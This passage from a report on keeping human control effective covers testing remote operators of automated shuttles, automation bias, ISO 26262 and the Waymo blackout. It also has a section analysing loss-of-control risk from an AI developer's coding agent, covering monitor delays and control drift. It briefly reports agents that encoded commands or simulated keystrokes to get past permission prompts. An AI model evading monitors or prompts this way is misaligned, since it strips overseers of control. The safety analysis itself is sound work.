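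*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, expects engineers to combine several methods. They may be able to prove mathematically that a control module behaves correctly, but they can only estimate how often a neural network or an operator misses an object. The report also warns that coordination between a machine and its operator can introduce new failures.

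### From a walk-through to the street

It makes sense to begin with cheap tests that expose obvious mistakes, and to continue with expensive ones that resemble real service.

In a walk-through, the operators, a shift supervisor and an engineer go through a scenario step by step with a mock-up of the console. If the scenario is a shuttle stopped on the level crossing, the operator might say that she would ring the railway, and then discover that the number is on a sheet in the manager's office. An afternoon is enough to find a gap like that. TNO used a similar exercise on paper to try out a method for finding mode confusion, a driver's mistaken belief about what the automation is doing. It applied the method to a Mercedes-Benz EQS with an automated driving system. However, a walk-through cannot show whether the operator would notice the stopped shuttle, because somebody has just told her about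 it.

The company can use a simulation to test whether real operators can control the shuttles. Each operator gets six simulated shuttles, the usual flow of requests and the network delays of a busy hour. ISO's technical report on drivers who take over from automation (2020) lists drowsiness, mind wandering and the time available among the factors that affect how well they do it. Testers should reproduce such factors where possible and record any they can't reproduce.

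Test results also depend on who takes part. *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies* points out that researchers usually test few people, because sessions are long and simulators are expensive, so one unusual participant can distort the result. People who are experienced with technology may also respond differently from novices. If the company used its own software engineers as operators, they would probably perform better in the test than the real operators would in the control room.

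Someone also has to check the simulator. The European rules on driver control assistance systems (published on EUR-Lex) combine an audit of the design with physical tests. They also include principles for judging whether a manufacturer's simulation is credible. The shuttle company could repeat ten simulated emergencies on a closed track. If operators need 2.5 seconds to react in the simulator but 3.5 seconds on the track, the company cannot use the simulator's times to show that it meets the requirement.

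In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a fault and observe what happens. On the track, they can make the software ignore a dummy in the lane or delay the video by three seconds. The operators have agreed to these tests but do not know when one will come, because a warning would tell them when to look. One shuttle on the console is real and the rest are simulated. The real one carries a safety driver, who can brake if the operator misses the dummy.

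Finally, a field trial puts a few shuttles on the real route, each with an attendant who can stop it. The trial shows how often the shuttles send requests for help, how long operators take to respond, and which shortcuts operators invent. It can also show that the company tested for the wrong thing, for instance if most requests occur because schoolchildren make the shuttles stop for fun.

### Measuring an intervention

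Testers need at least four measures, because any one of them can look good while control is poor.

| Measure | What testers record | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The share of dangers that the operator notices in time | Operators notice more when they expect a danger |
| Time to intervene | The time from when a danger comes into view until the operator sends a command | The average leaves out operators who never respond |
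| Correct intervention | The share of dangers for which the operator sends the right command to the right shuttle | A quick "stop" may look like a success even on a level crossing |
| False intervention | The share of harmless situations in which the operator intervenes | A low rate can still produce many needless stops |

Recording whether operators notice a problem separately from whether they intervene helps the company choose a remedy. To find out what operators notice, testers can track their eyes, or pause the simulation and ask what each shuttle is doing. If operators see the child but don't press the button, a better camera will not help. They may be waiting for the shuttle to brake by itself, or they may fear a complaint about delays.

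False interventions matter because dangers are rare. Suppose the shuttles meet 10,000 pedestrians and the software misses ten of them. An operator catches nine of the ten, and needlessly stops a shuttle for 1 per cent of the other 9,990. She makes about 109 stops, only nine of them necessary. The town might accept this, since a needless stop often delays the shuttle by only a few seconds. But a standing passenger can fall, and an operator who is nearly always wrong to intervene may begin to hesitate.

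### How many trials are enough

The company requires operators to stop a shuttle in time in 95 per cent of staged emergencies. If their true success rate were exactly 95 per cent, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.0485 for 59 trials. Operators with a lower success rate would complete 59 trials without a failure even less often, so that result supports a success rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Supporting a success rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence requires 299 trials without a failure, calculated from 0.99ⁿ.

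If the company wants to allow one failure, it needs 93 trials to support the 95 per cent claim, and it has to decide this before testing starts. If testers see a failure in the first 59 trials and keep adding more until the total looks good, the calculation no longer holds. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), a paper from BMW, likewise advises researchers not to add participants after a disappointing result.

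The paper also shows how quickly failures lower the success rate that researchers can claim for the population. With four failures among 59 participants, they can claim only 85 per cent. Guidelines on distracting displays from the US road safety agency NHTSA allow three of 24 participants to fail. The success rate in that sample is 87.5 per cent, but it supports a claim of only about 70 per cent for drivers in general.

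These figures assume that the trials are independent. The shuttle company might employ ten operators and give each six trials. Somebody who misreads the display once will probably misread it again, so 60 trials with ten people contain less information than 60 trials with 60 people. If the correlation between trials by the same person is 0.3, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 24 independent trials. Completing all 60 trials without a failure then supports a success rate of only about 88 per cent.

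The test conditions also limit the claim, since 60 trials on dry mornings provide no evidence about rain at night. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, want engineers to report the conditions, the type of fault, the deadline and the sample size with every success rate. They also rely on the lower confidence bound rather than the rate itself. If a shuttle stops safely in 198 of 200 injected faults, its success rate is 99 per cent, but the lower bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 97 per cent.

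### When the operator and the machine share a camera

Suppose the automatic brakes miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the operator catches 9 in 10 of those. Then both safeguards miss 1 obstacle in 10,000 (1/1,000 × 1/10).

But the software and the operator may depend on the same forward camera. When a low sun hides a pedestrian from the software, it probably hides the pedestrian from the operator too. An operator who catches 9 in 10 obstacles chosen at random might therefore catch only 2 in 10 of those that the software misses. In that case 1/1,000 × 8/10, or 8 in 10,000, get through. The risk is eight times as high as it would be if she caught 9 in 10 of them, although the camera, the software and the operator may each have passed a separate test.

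To prove directly that only 1 obstacle in 10,000 gets through, the company would have to test about 30,000 obstacles without a single failure. It also cannot wait for the field trial to supply the evidence. If the fleet brakes for 50 obstacles a day and misses 1 in 1,000, it misses one every 20 days. Collecting 59 misses would take more than three years, and each could injure somebody.

Looking for the shared weakness takes much less effort. Testers can take recordings of ten obstacles that the software missed, mix them into ordinary video and show them to operators. If operators catch only 2 in 10 such obstacles on average, the chance that they catch six or more of the ten is below 1 per cent, so even this small test would expose the problem. The remedy is a sensor that doesn't depend on the same light, such as radar, whereas training the operators would do little.

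### Experiments on human supervisors

People can take over from a machine fairly reliably if it alerts them clearly. The BMW paper applies its method to experiments by Naujoks and colleagues, with groups of 21 or 22 drivers. Every driver had their hands on the wheel within seven seconds when a sound accompanied the request to take over, but the slowest drivers took more than 20 seconds when the request was only visual. This shows how much a simple design choice can affect how quickly drivers respond, although putting their hands on the wheel is not the same as steering correctly.

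Drivers can also correct some errors that come without warning. *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which 61 participants experienced sudden steering faults at up to 110 kilometres per hour. They could recover from fairly strong faults as long as they had at least one hand on the wheel. A shuttle operator has no such physical contact with the vehicle and has to notice a steering fault on a screen.

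Watching the road does not guarantee a response. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) asked 76 drivers to supervise a highly reliable car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one drivers hit it even though they were looking at it, probably because they had come to expect the car to deal with obstacles. Checking that operators keep their eyes on the screen is therefore not enough to ensure that they can control the system.

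Mode confusion also affects attentive people. TNO reviews several studies of drivers in a Tesla Model S on public roads. Mica Endsley recorded her own experience with the car for six months and found that mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The automation lever was directly below the indicator lever, so she sometimes made the car speed up when she wanted to change lanes. In another study, drivers often discovered their mistake because a researcher mentioned it or the car behaved unexpectedly, rather than by reading the display. None of these confusions led to a dangerous situation. TNO warns that a late reaction may also come from distraction or a high workload, so testers have to ask drivers what mode they thought the car was in.

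People also miss more signals as a session goes on. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent after that. Shuttle operators have a more varied job, so the figures may not apply to them. Still, a company that tests its operators for 20 minutes learns little about how they perform in the seventh hour of a shift.

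Automation bias appears in experiments where the machine is sometimes wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, with or without a computer that pointed out important events. Students without the computer responded to 97 per cent of the events. Those with it responded to only 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out. When the computer gave wrong advice, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the instruments in front of them were correct. Professionals may do better than these students.

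A more recent experiment suggests that training does not solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using such models, including how to judge their answers critically. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. They had the authority to ignore or correct the advice, but often didn't notice that they should.

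People and AI can also do well together. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each image, with screening supported by AI. The software marked suspicious areas and sorted the images by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists still made the decisions. With AI support, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44 per cent less reading. No group was screened by AI alone, so the trial shows that the whole arrangement worked but not how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught. The radiologists also had time to examine each image, unlike an operator who must react when a child runs into the road.

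These experiments suggest that supervisors do best when the machine alerts them to a specific decision and gives them time to make it, and worst when they have to notice, without a prompt, that a usually reliable machine has made a mistake. The shuttle company should therefore expect its operators to handle parked lorries better than missed pedestrians, and should not use good results with lorries to justify confidence about pedestrians.

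The same research shows that staging failures too often can give a company misleading results. If testers stage a failure every ten minutes, operators will expect failures and look for them, whereas in service they may wait months for a dangerous one. The company can stage a single failure late in a long session, but each operator is truly surprised only the first time, so ten operators provide only ten such trials. Even ten successes support a success rate of only about 74 per cent. The company must either recruit more people for the test or accept weak evidence about how operators handle surprises. If it accepts weak evidence, it should design the shuttles so that safety depends less on operators noticing rare failures.

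### The controllability classes of ISO 26262

Car makers already have a functional safety standard, ISO 26262, that connects what people can do with how reliable the machine has to be. It covers dangers from faults in road vehicles' electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each dangerous event by how severe the harm could be (S), how often drivers are exposed to the situation (E) and how well a driver could avoid the harm (C).

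| Class | Drivers who can avoid the harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Practically all |
| C1 | At least 99 per cent |
| C2 | At least 90 per cent |
| C3 | Fewer than 90 per cent |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that engineers add the three ratings if none of them is zero. The sum determines the automotive safety integrity level, which sets how rigorously they have to develop the part. A total of 7 gives level A, the least demanding, and a total of 10 gives level D. For a fault that could kill (S3) in an everyday situation (E4), C1 gives a total of 8 and level B, while C3 gives level D, so engineers have to do more to prevent a fault that drivers cannot cope with. From automation level 3, at which the car drives itself under some conditions, the rating generally rises to C3, because the person on board may be unable to drive.

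HFM-322, a NATO workshop on human control of AI, proposed that designers of AI systems learn from these classes. The most useful lesson is probably that human control counts as a safeguard only against a particular danger, and only with evidence. An organisation that says "an operator supervises the system" would have to show what share of operators can avert a specific harm and, if the share is low, build a more reliable machine.

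This approach would give the shuttle operators little credit. By the queue calculation behind the workload requirement, the five other shuttles occupy an operator for about 44 per cent of the time that any one shuttle is moving. Even an operator who made no mistakes could therefore respond at once to no more than 56 per cent of sudden dangers, which is well within C3. With only two shuttles per operator, the figure rises to 91 per cent, which is just inside C2, but only if the operator never makes a mistake.

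The classes can also suggest more certainty than the evidence justifies. Engineers commonly support a C2 rating with a test in which 20 out of 20 ordinary drivers succeed. According to the BMW paper, this shows a success rate of at least 85 per cent, for which 19 drivers would have been enough. Showing 90 per cent, the lower limit of C2, would take 29 drivers. A C1 rating would take 299, but the paper considers studies with more than 100 participants impossible in practice. It recommends expert assessment instead, which is cheaper but relies on the judgement that the test was meant to replace.

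The classes also do not transfer directly to other systems. Shinde and colleagues point out that the classes assume an attentive driver. Monkhouse (2022) likewise concludes in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* that engineers need to re-examine controllability when a person and a machine share control. ISO 26262 also covers faults, whereas nothing was faulty when the shuttle failed to brake for the crouching delivery driver. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers from a system that works as designed. TNO gives the example of a camera system that cannot detect objects in heavy fog.

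For vehicles without a driver, Shinde and colleagues propose rating the machine's own ability to switch to a fallback, such as a controlled stop, before harm occurs. They call this transferability and give it four classes, from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no achievable fallback). They then compare the class claimed for the design with the class that tests support in a particular place. For example, a shuttle that halts when it loses its video link might be designed as T1, but tests on a level crossing, where halting is itself dangerous, would support only T3. Because the gap is two classes, Shinde and colleagues would reject the claim for that place unless the engineers change the design or keep the shuttles away from the crossing.

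Shinde and colleagues also want to measure predictability, meaning how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do in time to respond. The company could show cyclists recordings of an approaching shuttle, stop the video and ask whether the shuttle is about to give way. They offer both ideas to standards bodies as additions to ISO 26262, but the thresholds for each class still need calibration.

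### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

By now the company has track measurements, simulator results, replayed recordings and a field trial, and none of them shows on its own that people can control the fleet. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim and states what the argument assumes. For the street with parked vans, the claim might be that a shuttle will not hit a person who steps into its lane more than 20 metres ahead. The company could support it as follows:

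- The automatic brakes stop the shuttle within 20 metres, even with any one sensor or computer disabled. The evidence comes from track tests with dummies.
- Operators catch some of the people the software misses. The evidence comes from unannounced faults in long simulator sessions.
- The software and the operators do not miss the same people for the same reason. The evidence comes from replayed recordings of real misses.
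- The street, the staffing and the network resemble those in the tests. The evidence comes from the field trial and the control room's records.

The structure shows what follows when one piece of evidence fails. If the replayed recordings show that operators catch only 2 in 10 of the obstacles the software misses, the company can no longer claim that only 1 obstacle in 10,000 gets through. It has to add a sensor, show that the brakes are good enough with little help from the operators, or weaken its claim and ask the town whether it accepts the higher risk.

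A well-organised argument can still be wrong. TNO notes that a false assumption, which engineers may never have written down, makes the whole chain of reasoning unsound. Topcu and colleagues add that an argument is useful only in the context it was made for, so its writers should state what it does not guarantee. The argument here guarantees nothing about a person who steps out ten metres ahead. The company also benefits from a favourable conclusion. The town could pay an independent reviewer to look for evidence against each claim, and could ask an experienced operator what the simulator leaves out.

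### Whether anyone can certify a human–machine team

Authorities usually approve the machine and license the person separately. Topcu and colleagues expect operators to need some kind of licence even if engineers can assure the autonomous system. But a licensed operator and an approved shuttle may still be unsafe together, just as a good driver may press the wrong lever in an unfamiliar car. Aviation partly addresses this problem by requiring pilots to qualify on the specific type for many aircraft.

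There are serious obstacles to certifying people and machines together as a team. Topcu and colleagues find it unclear how to specify what an autonomous system should be certified against, partly because the line between human and machine authority is blurred. They also report a lack of testbeds and methods for measuring how well people and machines work together in realistically complex settings. A team changes whenever somebody leaves, and the same operator performs differently at the end of a night shift. Authorities also face a dilemma, because nobody should run a system on a large scale without assurance, but complete assurance requires large-scale experience.

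These objections count more against certifying particular people as a permanently safe team than against certifying an arrangement that different people can fill. The town could approve a specific version of the software and console for named streets and weather conditions, with a maximum number of shuttles per operator and a minimum standard of training. Each new operator would have to pass the same unannounced tests before joining a shift. The approval would be provisional and cover only a few shuttles at first, so the company could gain experience without exposing the whole town to an error in the tests.

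Such a certificate would also have to specify which changes invalidate it. Topcu and colleagues ask, without answering, when an update requires recertification of the system, the operators or both. For the shuttles, a reasonable rule is to decide by whether the update changes what operators should expect the shuttle to do. If an update makes the motor more efficient, testing the vehicle is probably enough. If it makes the shuttles pull away two seconds sooner, every operator's expectations are out of date, and the company has to test the team again even though the code passed all its checks.

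## Keeping control effective in operation

The town approved the arrangement that the testers saw, with twelve shuttles, one version of the software and newly trained operators. All of this starts to change on the first day of service, and most of the changes are too small for anyone to call a new design.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how a fleet can outgrow its human support. The robotaxi company Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it goes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations out of caution during early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. This time nearly a third of the city lost power. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at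 junctions and added to the congestion.

According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), some signals were dark by noon, requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and over 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. But according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

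The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software mostly worked as intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

### How a tested design loses control

Changes in workload are the easiest to quantify. Suppose the shuttle company opens its service with both operators sharing one queue, and 4 per cent of requests wait over five minutes. A year later, deliveries along the route have increased, and a shuttle needs help after 20 minutes instead of 30. Under the same queue model, 11 per cent of requests now wait over five minutes, more than twice the share the requirement allows.

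Exceptions are harder to notice as they accumulate. During roadworks, a manager lets the shuttles use a street where nobody has tested them. The roadworks end after two weeks, but the permission stays in the software because nobody has the job of removing it. Updates also change how the shuttles behave, and the weather or a power cut can take the fleet outside its operational design domain.

Operators also lose their skills and have to take over without knowing what led up to a problem, as Bainbridge warned in the 1980s. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, add that on a warship with a small crew, taking over may be only somebody's secondary duty. They therefore advise designers of such ships to avoid, if possible, systems that run themselves most of the time but still need a person in some conditions. The shuttle company cannot follow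 this advice, because its whole service is such a system. But a shuttle, unlike a warship in battle, can usually stop and wait.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

None of these changes has to involve a broken part or a forbidden act. Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study how normal variation in several activities can combine into a bad result. His book *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (2018) starts from the premise that no set of rules describes work completely. People adjust to the time, tools and information they have, and because these are limited, the adjustments are only approximate. They nearly always make work succeed, but occasionally they make it fail. Hollnagel therefore wants analysts to understand how an activity normally goes well before they ask why it once went badly.

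Analysts using STPA look for commands that could be unsafe. With FRAM, they instead divide an activity into functions, which are things that people, machines or organisations do to produce a result. Each function has up to six aspects, which the table shows for an operator's function "to settle a request for help".

| Aspect | Meaning | For the operator | Ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A request from a stopped shuttle | Several requests arrive together |
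| Output | The result | Permission to pass, or an order to wait | Permission comes after the gap in traffic has closed |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The operator has confirmed that she has taken over | She confirms before she has looked properly |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up | Her attention, and a fresh picture | Her attention falls late in the shift |
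| Control | What guides the function | The written procedure, and what colleagues expect | Experienced operators follow the procedure less closely |
| Time | Limits on when or how long | An answer within five minutes | Impatient passengers make the limit feel shorter |

One function affects another when its Output is also an aspect of the other. For example, a manager's rota determines how many operators are on duty, and those operators are a Resource for settling requests. Hollnagel describes variation in an Output by timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). Even an acceptable Output requires whoever receives it to adjust somewhat, so variation can pass from one function to the next.

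Analysts may treat some functions as constant while the activity lasts. Hollnagel calls these background functions and regards them as part of the boundary of the system under study. The rota is a background function in a study of one request, but it belongs in the foreground in a study of a whole year because managers keep changing it.

Two small changes to the shuttle service show how variation adds up. Suppose each shuttle needs help after 28 minutes instead of 30, and operators take six seconds longer over each request because they now talk to the passengers. With either change alone, the share of requests that wait over five minutes stays just below the 5 per cent limit. Together, the changes raise it to 5.6 per cent without anyone doing anything wrong.

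Variation can also reinforce itself, for example when operators hurry to clear a long queue. If they settle each request in 2.5 minutes instead of three, but one in four shuttles gets stuck again, each obstacle takes 2.5/(1 − 0.25) = 3.3 minutes of work on average, and the queue grows. Hollnagel calls a noticeable effect of this kind functional resonance, by analogy with small pushes that make a swing go higher. A supervisor can damp the variation by withdrawing two shuttles when the queue grows.

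To find such combinations, analysts have to know how people really work. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, distinguishes work as imagined from work as done. Work as imagined is what people believe they or others do, which is always a simplification. Work as done is what people actually do when goals shift and time, staff or equipment runs short.

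The shuttle company's procedure tells operators to watch a 20-second replay before they let a shuttle pass an obstacle, but they skip it for the bakery van that parks in the same place every morning. The shortcut keeps the queue short and contributes to the waiting times that managers admire. One morning, the baker's son climbs out on the traffic side and walks behind the van, which only the replay would have shown. If a manager just forbids the shortcut, the queue will grow at the busiest hour. A better response would be to ask the operators why they skip the replay, and perhaps to give the van another place to unload.

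ICAO considers FRAM better suited to systems already in operation than to early concepts, but warns that it takes a lot of time and detailed information. The method may also be a poor fit for very small organisations. The shuttle company has only about ten operators, so it would do well to model a single activity, such as passing parked vehicles, by watching it for a few shifts.

### An AI developer's coding agent

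Companies that develop advanced AI now let AI agents write and change their internal software, and they too must keep people in control as the work grows. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three systems-safety methods to a generic company of this kind. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed the company's controls mainly from laws and from documents by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The analysis examined what could still go wrong even though the company limits the agent's access, monitors its sessions and has staff review its code.

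One of the three, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is a method for checking whether an outline of a system names a controller, a command and feedback for everything that needs control. Four control actions had no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the agent may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it falls
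- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California law requires developers to assess this risk and report such incidents. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have owners for these tasks without naming them publicly. They also found no named author in the documents for the rules of four safeguards, including the sandbox that confines the agent. Reviewers judge code changes one at a time, so they may not notice when many small permissions add up to a large one.

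Carlucci and colleagues report another gap: one named officer can expand a model's use before a full audit, but nobody has matching authority to reduce it. This finding is less certain, because in their own table of controls the executive safety officer can also restrict deployment. The gap may be only that nobody has the authority to restrict a running model at short notice.

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to examine the safety team's command to shut down a running copy of the agent. The command is useless if it arrives after the agent has done the harm. This can happen when the team recognises the danger but has to wait for internal approval, or when the warning is stuck in a queue. The command can also fail because automated systems have already picked up the harmful code and spread it. In the public documents that give a figure, a person reviews a flagged interaction about 30 minutes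 after it ends. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would complete 180 more in that time. Carlucci and colleagues would require the company to detect such a gap and then slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up.

Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine how controls that work as designed can weaken through ordinary use. The same policies shape how developers use a coding agent, what the agent may do, how staff review its code and when the monitor raises an alert. Over months, staff may grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught a problem, and keep the old review rules while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the safety margin. Carlucci and colleagues call this correlated control drift.

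Such drift can be hard to see in any one safeguard. If three independent checks each miss 1 dangerous change in 10, then 1 in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check starts to miss 2 in 10, then 8 in 1,000 get through, so the risk has grown eightfold even though each check may look only slightly weaker to the company.

A new model can make a monitor out of date overnight, because the agent's abilities and habits change while the monitor keeps the settings that suited the previous model. Carlucci and colleagues describe two other ways control can weaken. Over months, as the agent writes more of the code and the tests, people come to judge its later work against its own earlier judgements. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so they tend to confirm what it intended instead of examining the code independently. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring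 that runs after a session ends, so it may not correct reviewers before they accept the code.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled work as imagined, using published descriptions and no operational data, so they cannot say whether controls are drifting at any real company. Other analysts could derive a different control structure from the same documents. A language model produced about 250 candidate loss scenarios, and a second model grouped them into roughly 30 types. The researchers did not rank them by likelihood or severity.

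FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best, and that nobody works against the controls. All four patterns can arise without a hostile agent, but the assumption looks fragile because the study's own sources describe agents that disguised commands by encoding them, or simulated keystrokes to get past a permission prompt. An agent that looked for the weakest check would gain more from drift than a FRAM model suggests. Carlucci and colleagues also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little, because an AI agent's output varies as much as a person's.

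The study's most practical result is a list of things to measure repeatedly, including the share of activity the monitor covers, the time from an alert to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, the quality of sampled reviews, and the number and age of exceptions. A safety assessment before launch cannot detect later changes in any of these.

### An operating routine for the shuttles

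The shuttle company can begin with limits it checks before each run. The software confirms that the shuttle has an approved version, that its brakes have passed their test and that the network delay is below half a second. The shift supervisor confirms that two qualified operators are present and that the day's street closures are in the system. The company needs measurable limits, so "heavy rain" might become "more than 4 millimetres an hour at the depot's gauge". If conditions cross a limit during a run, the shuttle goes to the next safe stopping place and stays there.

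The fleet as a whole needs limits too. Each Waymo car could handle a single dark junction, but hundreds of cars at dark junctions needed more help than the remote staff could give. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) adds that some of the robotaxis blocked one another. Remote workers may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car as independent. If a power cut stops all twelve shuttles at once, the last one waits 15 minutes for one of the two operators. With 24 shuttles and the same staff, it would wait 33 minutes. The shuttle company could therefore decide in advance to park most of the fleet as soon as three junctions lose power.

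During operation, the company monitors a few indicators. Each has one threshold that triggers a review of the cause and another that triggers an immediate restriction.

| Indicator | Review the cause when | Restrict use when |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | More than 5 per cent of a week's requests wait over five minutes | Six requests are waiting at once: the supervisor withdraws shuttles |
| Intervention delay | Operators are late in four or more of a quarter's 30 unannounced drills | An operator is late in a real emergency: the speed cap on that street falls |
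| Open exceptions | More than five are open | An exception passes its expiry date: the original rule returns automatically |
| Practice hours | An operator has had under two hours of practice this month | The same operator falls short again next month: no supervising alone |

These values have to allow for chance. An eight-hour shift produces about 170 requests. If waits are independent and the true share of long waits stays at 4 per cent, about one shift in four will still exceed 5 per cent. Measured over a week of 14 shifts, the chance of a false alarm falls below 1 per cent. Long waits tend to cluster, so the real rate of false alarms will be somewhat higher. The trigger for withdrawing shuttles can be immediate because, according to the queue model, six requests wait at once for only about half a minute in a 16-hour day.

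Drills give weaker evidence. Ten operators doing one drill each per month produce 30 results a quarter. If operators still succeed 95 per cent of the time, they will fail four or more drills in about 6 per cent of quarters. If their success rate has dropped to 85 per cent, they will reach the four-failure trigger in about two quarters out of three. More drills would improve those odds, but operators would come to expect them.

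Operators may also change their behaviour to suit an indicator. If managers reward short waits, operators can clear requests without looking, so the company should also count how many shuttles get stuck again within five minutes. A supervisor can watch ten recordings a week to check whether operators saw what they needed to.

The earlier rule was to retest the team whenever an update changes what operators should expect. The gap after a model change suggests that the company must also retest any safeguard it adjusted to the old version and reset the indicators. For example, if an update lets the shuttles pass most parked lorries without help, waiting times will look excellent even if the operators are losing practice. The company should try the update on two shuttles for a week, set new trigger values from the results, and keep the old version ready to restore.

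Fleet growth is also a change, even though it isn't released as an update. Waymo is revising its confirmation rules to match its current scale. The shuttle company could repeat its workload test, including a power cut, whenever it adds two vehicles or changes the rota.

### Who may restrict the service

A trigger value is of little use if the person who sees it has to ask permission to act. In San Francisco, the service was suspended about 55 minutes after requests surged. At the shuttle company, any operator may stop any shuttle. The shift supervisor may reduce the fleet, lower speeds or suspend the service without asking a manager, and the town's duty officer can order the same. Lifting a restriction should require two people, including one from outside the control room, because those on shift are under pressure to resume.

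Suspending a service can itself create a hazard, because twelve shuttles that stop where they are become obstacles. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. The supervisor needs a similar plan with named parking places, and the operators need to practise it.

People outside the company must also be able to reach someone with authority. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the surge in requests for remote assistance, the SFCTA reports. The same event therefore increased both the need for the hotline and the wait. The shuttle company should have the hotline answered by someone who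 does not handle the shuttles' requests for assistance, and should test it every week.

### From incidents back to design

Each incident review should name the requirement or assumption that proved wrong, the person who will change it, and the test that will show whether the change worked. Suppose operators answered late during a storm because four shuttles lost their position at once. The engineers could improve the shuttles' positioning in rain, or the company could lower the rain limit until they have. Telling the operators to work faster would leave the design unchanged. Hollnagel holds that success and failure arise in the same way, so the reviewers should also examine a few uneventful shifts, where they can see shortcuts that have not yet hurt anyone.

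After the blackout, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It also created a way to mark a region as without power, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. These changes address the cause of the backlog but also remove some human checks. Whether that is wise depends on how often remote workers had told cars not to go, which Waymo's accounts do not report. If they almost never did, the confirmations took time and added little safety. If they did so one time in 50, the cars would need a better way to judge a dark junction before Waymo could safely drop the check.

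### What the routine costs and who should see the results

Each month, two hours of practice for each of ten operators takes 20 hours, a weekly review by four people takes about 17, the checks before service take about eight, and a half-day retest of one update with five operators and two testers takes 28. These total 73 hours, or roughly half a full-time post. Staffing a third console for 16 hours a day would take about 480 hours a month, so the routine takes much less staff time than adding operators. But it doesn't replace extra operators, and it may produce evidence that the company needs them. The hours also have to come from the rota. If operators practise during busy shifts, the routine will lengthen the queue it is meant to monitor.

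Operators and supervisors need to see the waiting times as they happen. Managers need weekly figures for each shift. Results for individual operators should go only to the trainer, because people who fear for their jobs will find ways to look good in drills. The supplier needs every finding about its software.

The town has the strongest claim to figures that the company might prefer to keep private. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) cites Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who sees the blackout as evidence that authorities need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance, which they can hardly do without data. Waymo "remained tight-lipped" at a conference before the state regulator on 9 January 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).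 Three weeks later it voluntarily disclosed the number of stops, but maintained that such data in its quarterly reports are confidential. At the hearing in March, it still declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants, but that figure does not show how many were on duty or how many cars each one served.

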